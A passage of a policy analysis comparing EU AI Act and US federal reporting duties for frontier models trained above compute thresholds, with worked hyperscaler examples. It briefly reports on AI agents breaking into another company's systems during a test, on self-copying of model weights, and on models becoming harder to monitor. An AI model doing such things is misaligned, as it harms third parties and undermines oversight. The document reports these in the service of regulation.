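Debate about using that power had begun by the summer of 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states that September.

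In October 2025 the Commission's research centre published the study by Erben and colleagues, who propose reviewing the threshold regularly with help from regulators and expert groups. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) then listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. That order is awkward because the Commission would need those criteria to catch capable models that fell below a higher threshold.

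Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to changing the 10^25 threshold. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it within months. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July did not suspend or postpone the duties on general-purpose models. No public report of a delegated act changing the threshold has appeared since, so providers still have to use 10^25.

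Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would bring it into line with California's and New York's. The model in the worked example would then be presumed to pose systemic risk only after the reinforcement learning, not after the original run. A hyperscaler's duties would probably change little for its largest models, but it could leave some mid-sized ones out of its notifications.

In preparing the recommendations due by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must consider under SB 53 whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test could be simpler, and whether it can be verified externally. A compute threshold makes it fairly easy for developers to tell in advance, but it is harder for outsiders to verify when the developer owns the chips. The department can only recommend changes, so the 10^26 threshold will stay unless the legislature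 votes to change it.

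## Federal reports under the Defense Production Act and what followed them

The federal government imposed the first American duty to report on large AI training runs, using the Defense Production Act of 1950 rather than a new law. The Act lets the president direct industry towards the needs of national defence, and section 705 lets him demand information from companies. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to use section 705 to demand information from AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but left the Act unchanged, and his administration has since turned to export licences and voluntary agreements.

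### The power to demand information

Most of the Act concerns production. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president can make companies put government contracts ahead of other work and use loans and purchases to expand the supply of critical goods. To use these powers sensibly, he has to know what industry can produce.

Section 705 lets the president require reports and records from "any person", inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. He may do this "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as quoted in the Federal Register. The information must be necessary or appropriate, "in his discretion", to enforce or administer the Act. This expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, a term that also covers energy production, homeland security and critical infrastructure.

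An earlier executive order delegated this power to the Commerce Department, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it to survey whole industries. Most surveys cover employment, supply chains, finances and production, and BIS conducts them at the request of the armed forces and other agencies. Companies must answer or face a fine of up to $10,000. The same maximum applies to anyone who breaks the rule that keeps most answers confidential.

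Section 705 applies to companies whether they rent or own their computers, and whether or not they have sold anything. It lets the government directly question a hyperscaler that trains models for its own use, which a duty on outside suppliers does not.

### Model reports and cluster reports

Section 4.2(a) of the order had two parts. The first required companies that were developing dual-use foundation models, or showing an intent to, to keep the government informed about three subjects:

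- their current and planned training, including how they protected it against tampering and intrusion
- who owned the model's weights, who possessed them, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

BIS was especially interested in red-team results on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop or obtain biological weapons, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, could be used to influence "real or virtual events", or could copy or spread itself.

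The second part covered companies, individuals and other organisations that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, but not what they used it for. A company that also trained models had to file both kinds of report.

Neither part depended on a product launch. The first applied once a company showed intent to develop a model, so it also covered models that nobody outside the company would use.

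### The survey of January 2024

On 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. This was the only time companies had to supply information under the order's model provisions.

BIS chose the recipients, so the survey's coverage depended on what BIS already knew. BIS was unlikely to overlook Google or Microsoft, but it could have missed a company that had not disclosed its plans. The survey also covered a single point in time, so a company that began planning a large training run in February 2024 would have had nothing to report in January.

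### The rule proposed in September 2024

The rule that BIS proposed on 11 September 2024 would have dealt with both weaknesses by requiring companies to report every quarter without being asked. An American company would have had to notify BIS if it had conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within the next six months. Notifications would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October.

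A cluster counted as large if its machines were connected by data-centre links of more than 300 gigabits per second and had a combined theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second. BIS excluded "sparsity", a technique that raises a chip's nominal speed by skipping some of the zeros in a calculation, but did not specify a number format. A company would have needed about 101,000 H100 chips to reach the threshold with 16-bit numbers, but only about 51,000 with 8-bit numbers. The owner of 70,000 chips might have used the 16-bit figure to argue that it was exempt, although "theoretical maximum" suggests that the faster 8-bit format counts.

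To notify BIS, a company would only have to send an email. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. The questions would have to cover the order's three subjects and any other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

A company with no more runs or clusters to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop filing. BIS would therefore have noticed if a company that had recently trained a large model failed to file.

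The draft rule covered clusters less carefully than models. Its list of required questions omitted a cluster's location and total power, though the order required companies to report both and BIS could still ask about them. The order also applied to anyone who possessed a cluster, whereas the rule applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of one. A hyperscaler that had completed its cluster before the rule took effect could therefore have argued that it had nothing to report. BIS's preamble to the rule weakens that argument because it includes companies that "have developed" large clusters, but a rule's text binds companies more than its preamble does.

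### What a hyperscaler would have filed

Suppose the rule had taken effect, and a hyperscaler planned to complete a cluster of 120,000 H100 chips in May and train a model on it for 60 days from 1 August. The cluster could perform about 1.2 × 10^20 16-bit operations per second, above the cluster threshold. At 40% utilisation, the training run would use about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, above the model threshold.

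| Notification due | On the cluster | On the model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Planned for May | Nothing, since the run is more than six months away |
| 15 April | Planned for May | Run planned for August and September |
| 15 July | Completed in May | Run planned for August and September |
| 15 October | Nothing new | Run completed in September |

The government would have learned about the cluster in January and about the run in April, three and a half months before training began. In answering the April questions, the company could have described its training plans and security, but it could not have sent test results because the model did not exist yet. The first results on the finished model might have reached BIS in November or later, when the company's staff could already have been using the model for weeks.

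If the company had then stopped training large models and building clusters, it would have sent its last confirmation in July two years after the run. A hyperscaler is unlikely to stop for that long, so it would have kept filing every quarter.

The duty to report plans mattered because clusters of this size work quickly. A cluster exactly at the threshold reaches 10^26 operations in about 29 days at 40% utilisation:

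10^26 ÷ (10^20 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

A company could therefore decide on a run in late April, finish it in June and first report it on 15 July without breaking the rule. This would be difficult for a laboratory that rents its machines, because it usually has to reserve them months ahead, but a hyperscaler can reassign its own machines at any time.

The cluster reports would also have given BIS a reason to question a company that declared a cluster but never declared a training run. The 120,000-chip cluster, for example, could perform about 3.7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Its owner might have had an innocent explanation, such as renting the machines to customers, running finished models, or training many smaller ones.

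BIS could not have made this comparison for clusters below the threshold, even those large enough to train a reportable model. If the owner of such a cluster failed to report a training run, BIS would have had no cluster report to lead it to ask about one.

### Objections to the reports

The main legal doubt is whether the order fits the purpose of the Act, because Section 705 supports defence production and the order was largely about AI safety. For example, testing whether a model can copy itself reveals little about how many aircraft or missiles American industry can build.

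BIS replied that the two subjects overlap. Makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI models. The government therefore needs to know how many American companies can supply advanced models, and whether it should encourage them to develop more. An unreliable model in military equipment could cause a fatal accident, and an enemy could disable a poorly protected one. If foreign adversaries could use advanced models to make weapons, the government might have to invest in defences.

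This is a good argument for collecting information on training plans, clusters and security. It is weaker for tests of whether a model can influence "real or virtual events", because those tests relate to production only through a possible future decision to pay for countermeasures. But the words "in his discretion" give the president broad latitude, which would have made a challenge difficult. No court reviewed the rule, because a company can ordinarily challenge a federal rule only once it is final.

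Other uses of the Act have drawn similar arguments. The Congressional Research Service recounts that some members of Congress opposed Biden's use of it to expand clean energy. Some analysts believe that the Act distorts markets in general. Trump has since used it for mineral and energy production, so presidents of both parties have evidently been willing to read "national defence" broadly.

A narrower legal objection is that section 705 is meant for studies, which come to an end, while the proposed rule had no end date. However, the section also allows the president to "require such reports" and to act by regulation, and neither power is limited to a single survey. BIS argued that it needed an ongoing assessment because the technology would keep changing the industries on which defence depends.

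Companies also had reason to worry about security, because the reports would have put the training plans and security measures of all the leading laboratories in one government office, which would have been an attractive target for spies. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. It also pointed to the Act's confidentiality rule, but that rule only deters officials from disclosing the information and does not protect it from hackers. This seems to be the strongest practical objection, and BIS had not answered it when the comment period closed in October 2024.

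The complaint about the burden of compliance is less persuasive. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all with ample resources, and that the new survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. The true figure could have been higher, because BIS could ask follow-up questions on almost anything related to safety and more companies would have crossed the thresholds each year if they stayed fixed, which is partly why BIS expected to update them.

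For a hyperscaler, both the paperwork and the penalty would have been negligible. If an hour on one chip costs the company $1, the maximum fine of $10,000 would cover about five minutes on the 120,000-chip cluster. A company that wanted to hide a training run would have worried more about its reputation and government contracts than about the fine.

### The revocation and the present state of section 705

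The reporting duties rested on a presidential order, so Trump could end them on his first day in office without asking Congress. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) was still a proposal in mid-November, and there is no public sign that the department finalised it afterwards. The quarterly reports therefore never became compulsory.

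The revocation ended companies' duty to report without being asked, but it left in place section 705 and the 2012 order that delegated the power to the Commerce Department. While the Act is in force, BIS can still send Google, Microsoft or Amazon a mandatory survey about models they have trained in their own data centres. It would have to connect the questions to national defence needs, as it did in 2024.

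That remaining power, section 705, will expire unless Congress renews it. Most of the Act is temporary, and section 705 is not among the four exempt provisions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The Act lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then revived it until 30 January 2026, and used the annual defence bill to extend it to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

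The latest extension is even shorter. The bill text in the Congressional Record (2026) moves the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that President Trump signed the bill on 2 September. Section 705 was therefore in force at the beginning of December 2026, but would expire within days unless Congress renewed it again.

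Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, so a permanent end is unlikely, but another gap is quite possible. Government funding and several other programmes expire on the same day. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicted either a broad package or another short extension, and reported that the defence bill, which had included the Act's extension a year earlier, had stalled in the Senate. During a gap, BIS could not rely on section 705 to demand new information from a developer.

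A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 and raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000, about the cost of 50 minutes on the cluster in the example. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but in mid-August the Senate had no matching bill. The bill would also set up a subcommittee to study how AI and other emerging technologies affect national defence, but it would not restore the reports on models and clusters.

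### Voluntary access before release

The Trump administration returned to the subject in June 2026 with an executive order on access to new models. According to S&P Global (2026), the order tells federal agencies to create a voluntary framework under which officials can examine a frontier model before the public gets it. A developer that takes part could open its model to officials as much as 30 days ahead of the launch and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who would also get the model early.

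The Biden order called for companies to describe their models, whereas this framework lets officials test the models. Testing can be more informative because officials can run tests that the company has not thought of or would prefer not to run. The Commerce Department has a unit for evaluating frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The new framework's timing is less favourable than that of the proposed reporting rule, under which the government would have learned about a training run up to six months before it began. Thirty days before release, the developer has finished most of the training and may have been using the model internally for months. The new framework is also voluntary, so a developer breaks no law by releasing its model without notice.

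### The licence letter to Anthropic

In the same month, the government also used compulsion. Shortly after Anthropic released two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed the company by letter that any foreign person would need a licence to access them. Anthropic could not reliably tell American users from foreign ones at scale, so it switched both models off for all customers. The Commerce Department partially reversed the restriction after about two and a half weeks of negotiations.

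BIS used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence where the general rules would not require one. BIS can send such a letter quickly. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through a review by several departments and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not need their approval to send the letter that makes a licence necessary.

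Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He would neither confirm nor deny a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House about the models' safeguards before the government acted. Officials are much less likely to get a warning like that from another company about a model its developer has shown to nobody.

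Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but argued that the process should be set by statute and be "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Several Democrats on the committee made a related complaint, including Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, who objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

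The letter also gave developers that intend to sell their models worldwide a strong reason to cooperate, although the June order calls cooperation "voluntary". When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler replied that developers had now learned what BIS can do to restrict a model's spread. He also said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, though he did not think more regulation in general would bring more national security.

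### The White House accord

Next, on 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

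These commitments concern how a company runs itself, so they could in principle cover models it has not released. An outside auditor with access to training records would be especially useful at a hyperscaler, where no separate cloud supplier holds a second set. But the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is not legally enforceable, so the government could not take a signatory to court for dismissing its auditor. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest data-centre owners that also train models, are not among the six companies.

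### Which measures bind, and which reach a model kept in-house

| Measure | Does it bind a developer? | Does it reach a model kept in-house? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 705 | Yes, once BIS makes a demand and while the Act is in force | Yes |
| Rule proposed in September 2024 | No; BIS apparently never finalised it | It would have |
| Executive order of June 2026 | No | No; the framework concerns access before public release |
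| Licence letter of June 2026 | Yes, but only Anthropic, and BIS has partially reversed it | Only where a foreign person has access |
| Accord of September 2026 | No | Possibly, through internal controls and audits |

The licence letter comes closest to a current restriction on an in-house model. It applied to "any foreign person", so unless it made an exception for employees, it also covered foreign engineers at Anthropic. A similar letter to a hyperscaler could force it to deny some of its own researchers access to a model. However, the letter restricts access to a model and does not require the company to report one, so BIS would have to know about the model before sending a letter.

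The threat behind the voluntary framework, limits on a model's dissemination, is also weak here. Such limits hurt a company that wants to sell the model, but they do much less harm to a hyperscaler that uses it only to write its own software or improve its next model, at least if its American staff can do the work.

In the summer of 2026 the White House also told AI companies to report security incidents, but there is no known penalty for failing to do so. A hyperscaler that trains a model above 10^26 operations and does not release it therefore has no enforceable federal duty to disclose it. BIS can ask about the model under section 705 if it suspects the model exists, but since January 2025 no federal rule has required companies to provide information that could give BIS reason to suspect this.

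### Bills in Congress

Only Congress could create a federal duty that the next president cannot revoke by order. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed an AI framework that would also have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would cover only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

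The bill would limit new state obligations on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, presumably the areas its own duties would cover. It defines developers by what they train, so it would cover a hyperscaler with its own data centre as well as a laboratory that rents capacity. Whether the hyperscaler would have to report a model it never releases depends on the wording of each duty.

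That question became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The danger arose during the developer's own evaluation, before any customer was involved. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam then pressed for provisions on containment and for a committee session in September to amend the bill. Rules on containment would apply most naturally to models being tested inside a company, so they could reach in-house models more directly than rules on publication.

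On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would let stricter state laws stand, but the full text was still unpublished at the end of the month. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Keith (2026) noted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal law on AI at the start of December.

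Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats are eager to act on AI but have not settled how. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for making frontier developers adopt a risk framework that covers development as well as deployment. The coverage of development is important for companies that keep models in-house. But President Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, and the law firm considers the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain.

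## Notification and further duties under the EU AI Act

The EU already requires providers to notify the European Commission of a large model before its training ends, and often before it begins, a duty the United States only proposed in its 2024 rule. Articles 51 and 52 of the EU AI Act determine which models this duty covers and when providers must give notice. Article 55 requires providers to test these models, limit their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

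### Which models a provider must notify

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, or if the European Commission designates it. Article 52 ties the duty to notify to the capabilities. On that wording, a provider that knew its model was among the best would arguably have to notify the Commission even if training took only 9 × 10^24 FLOP. In its guidelines, the Commission reads the duty more narrowly and currently recognises only two triggers: training compute above the threshold, and a large enough modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The Commission would have to find out about an efficient model just below the threshold in some other way.

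### The two-week deadline

The provider must notify "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks run from the day the model meets the requirement or the day "it becomes known that it will be met", which is usually earlier.

Recital 112, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, explains that companies allocate computing in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate a model's compute before the main training run, and an estimate above 10^25 floating-point operations starts the two-week notification period. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected use of compute, even after release.

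The timing of the duty is open to some dispute, because the Act refers to what is "known", while the Commission would require a notice once the provider can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to pass the threshold. A company that has reserved the chips but not yet given final approval may think the run likely without knowing it will happen. Only the Court of Justice can settle the point. A cautious company would notify on the earlier date, since an early notice has little downside.

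### A run on the company's own cluster

Suppose a hyperscaler plans the same run as in the earlier worked example, with 20,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation. It intends to sell the model in the EU.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Effect under the Act and guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Managers approve the run and reserve the chips; engineers estimate 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP | The two weeks begin |
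| 25 January | | Last day to notify |
| 1 March | Training starts | The model's "lifecycle" begins |
| 15 March | Training compute passes 10^25 FLOP | The model meets the threshold |
| 29 May | The original run ends | |
| 1 September | The company releases the model in the EU | |

The Commission should receive the notice five weeks before training starts and about seven months before release. If the notification period began only when the model passed the threshold, the company could wait until 29 March to notify.

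The deadline also avoids the gap in the federal proposal, which would have let a company finish a short run before reporting it. A company that decided on such a run in late April would have to notify the Commission by mid-May.

The start of the two-week notification period is harder to establish when the company owns the chips. A laboratory that rents 20,000 chips signs a dated contract, which is good evidence of when it knew how much compute it would use. A hyperscaler's decision appears only in its own minutes, emails and scheduling software. Engineers choose a model's size and the amount of training data before they start, and those two figures are enough to estimate the compute. The hyperscaler would therefore have a weak argument if it reserved the chips a week at a time and claimed that it did not know until the fifteenth day that the model would pass the threshold. But an official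 would need the company's internal documents to disprove that claim.

A company can also become subject to the notification duty after its initial estimate. If the hyperscaler had estimated 8 × 10^24 FLOP in January, it would not have had to notify, although the true figure could have been as high as 1.04 × 10^25 within the 30% margin that the Commission allows. If it then decided on 14 June to add reinforcement learning requiring another 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the expected total would rise to 1.1 × 10^25, and the notice would be due by 28 June.

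### What the notice contains

A notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement. For the European Commission, this mainly means the compute estimate and the method behind it. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* do not require the location of the data centre, the security of the weights or the results of safety tests, all of which Executive Order 14110 covered in some form. According to the guidelines, the provider files the notice through EU SEND, a platform for confidential documents.

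The Commission therefore learns little from the notice about how dangerous a model is. The notice is useful mainly because officials learn from it that the model exists and whom to question. This matters most when a hyperscaler trains the model on its own machines.

### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

To rebut the presumption, a provider has to show that its model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission wants benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model does not exist yet. It also strongly advises providers to add details such as the architecture, number of parameters and tools the model will use. The Commission considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider has a better chance with a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP than with one at 6.2 × 10^25.

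A model is compared with the most advanced models at the time of notification. These keep improving, so a model that would have been one of the best in 2024 may be ordinary in 2027. This could help a hyperscaler that trains a mid-sized model for cheap everyday use, but it is unlikely to help with a flagship.

The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, and they continue to apply while the Commission considers a provider's arguments against the classification. Article 52 sets no deadline for this review. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft of the decision, hear its reply and let it see the file. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end when the Commission informs the provider. The provider must notify again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

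Early notification limits the right to contest. Article 52 lets a provider make these arguments only "with" the notification, which the hyperscaler in the example must send before training starts. If the finished model is much weaker than forecast, the provider has no express right to reopen the question. The Act's reassessment procedure covers only models that the Commission has designated on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

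### Designation, reassessment and the public list

The Commission can designate a model without receiving a notice. If it discovers a model that the provider should have notified it about, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine. In the example, if the hyperscaler sent no notice and the Commission found out in October, the duties would still apply from 15 March.

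The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. It applies the criteria in an annex to the Act, which include the model's size, its benchmark results and its number of users. The provider's duties under such a designation start only when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

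Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article sets no deadline for the first list, and the Commission does not appear to have published one by the beginning of December 2026, sixteen months after the duties began to apply.

A public list would be an easy way to check on companies that own their computers. Researchers, rivals and employees could see that a well-known model was missing and ask why. Without a list, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has notified the Commission of a particular model unless the company or the Commission discloses it. Secrecy might justify leaving out a model that a company has only planned, but it is a poor reason to leave out models that millions of people already use.

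### The duties under Article 55

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission summarises these four duties in its answers to common questions.

| Duty | What the provider must do | What Article 55 requires it to send unasked |
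|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test the model with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools, including adversarial tests, and document them | Nothing |
| Risk mitigation | Assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from developing, releasing or using the model | Nothing |
| Serious incidents | Track and document incidents and possible remedies | A report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay |
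| Cybersecurity | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | Nothing, unless a breach is a serious incident |

Most of the duties in Article 55 are duties to act rather than to report. A provider that finds an alarming test result must deal with it, but Article 55 does not by itself require the provider to send it to the AI Office.

The Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, including theft of the model's parameters and cases in which the model copies them out itself. It also counts malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to events such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

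The cybersecurity duty covers the model's physical infrastructure, including the buildings and machines that hold it. The duty is therefore broader in practice for a company that owns its data centres, such as a hyperscaler, because it has to guard the sites itself. A laboratory that rents has the same duty but must meet much of it through its contract with the cloud company.

These duties apply before release. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the main training run, and it expects providers to assess and mitigate risks throughout. It would therefore expect the hyperscaler in the example to start on 1 March, six months before any customer in the EU can use the model. Whether the duties also apply to a model the company never intends to release is a separate question.

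### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify which tests are good enough or how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in much of this detail. Independent experts drafted it with input from model providers and others, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, as Legit.ng's *EU unveils recommendations to rein in powerful AI models* reported. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk.

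Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the member states have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and the AI Office mainly checks whether signatories follow it. The Commission may also reduce a fine if a company has kept its commitments under the Code. But following the Code does not create a legal presumption that the company complies with the Act. Only following harmonised standards, technical standards drawn up at the Commission's request, would do that, and the Code is a stopgap until they exist.

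Under the safety chapter, signatories also send the AI Office a safety and security framework, which sets out how they manage systemic risk, and a report on the model. Article 55 does not require providers to send either document.

A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under the Act, but it has to show in its own way how it meets them. The Commission expects it to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for example by comparing them point by point with the Code. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how the company works. A company can sign only some chapters, but it loses the advantages of signing for the rest.

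The Code is especially useful to the AI Office when it deals with companies that own their data centres, because under the Code the Office receives documents before anyone has a reason to suspect a problem.

### Dates and fines

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission expected any provider already training or planning a model with systemic risk for later release to notify it by 16 August. Its power to investigate and fine providers began a year after the duties did.

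A provider that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply for that model. The 2027 date covers the model for its whole lifecycle, including later training by the provider, so a company that greatly improves a model from 2024 without starting a new main training run could claim the later date for the improved version. This is something of a loophole, but it closes in August 2027 and doesn't cover new models trained from scratch.

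The Commission can fine a provider for failing to notify or for breaching its duties under Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* adds that it can also do so for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer. In each case, the Commission must first establish that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €200 billion, the maximum is €6 billion, which is a serious deterrent even for a hyperscaler, unlike the $10,000 maximum under section 705 of the American Defense Production Act.

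### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's unit for evaluating models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Around the same time, the Commission opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported, and the 60-member scientific panel held its first meeting. Employees are among the few people outside management who could know about a training run in a company's own data centre, so the whistleblower channel may matter more for hyperscalers than for laboratories that rent computing power.

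The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. Mondaq's date of 29 August must be too late, because Borak reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026).

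One set of questions covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other, on copyright, went to companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in an interview covered by TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies received the safety questions and about 20 received the copyright questions. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, but the Commission has not published the full list.

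The AI Office headed these letters "Simple request for information". Article 91 governs requests about models, and a provider that ignores one risks a fine. The heading could mislead a recipient because a company does not have to answer a simple request under the rules for AI systems.

The Commission took a sharper tone in September, when a journalist asked what the Act could do after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that providers should fix their problems and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

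According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. As of the start of December, there was no public record of a fine, restriction or recall under these rules.

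Four months is a short time for a regulator to reach a first penalty, so the lack of one does not show that the Commission is unwilling to impose penalties. The follow-up questions went to two companies whose incidents were already in the news, so they do not show that the AI Office could discover a model its provider had not disclosed.

### Industry's objections and the Commission's answers

Meta and Google publicly criticised the Code before it was finished. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief lobbyist, called its demands unworkable and technically unfeasible, according to Portfolio's *Indul a nagy brüsszeli AI-hadjárat* (2025). Virkkunen answered that the Code would limit reporting to what the Act already required.

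It is debatable whether the Commission kept that promise. Article 55 requires providers to report incidents, but signatories must also submit their safety framework and a report on each model. The Commission can reply that nobody has to sign, and that it could demand much of the same information under Article 91 anyway. But a company that refuses to sign must also report its measures and can expect more questions, so signing is not fully voluntary.

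A second complaint, about timing, came in July 2025, when more than 45 companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the Act by two years. They considered the rules unclear and argued that the Code, which was late, went beyond the law. Regnier replied that there would be no grace period and no pause (The Decoder, *No grace period, no pause*, 2025).

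The companies had reason to complain about the Code, which the Commission had promised for May but published only 23 days before the duties began. Despite Regnier's words, the Commission allowed something close to a grace period. It could not fine anyone for the first year, and it promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out all their commitments. When the EU amended the Act in July 2026, it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but not those for general-purpose models.

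Many companies also argue that the rules put Europe at a disadvantage. Virkkunen has said she wants less bureaucracy and that this is the EU's own aim rather than a concession to Washington. By October 2026 she was also citing competition as a reason for the rules, because companies under pressure from rivals may release products they have not tested enough. For models with systemic risk, the burden falls mainly on companies that can afford training runs above 10^25 FLOP, so they have a weaker case for relief than the smaller firms that build on their models.

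The American government has also applied pressure. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

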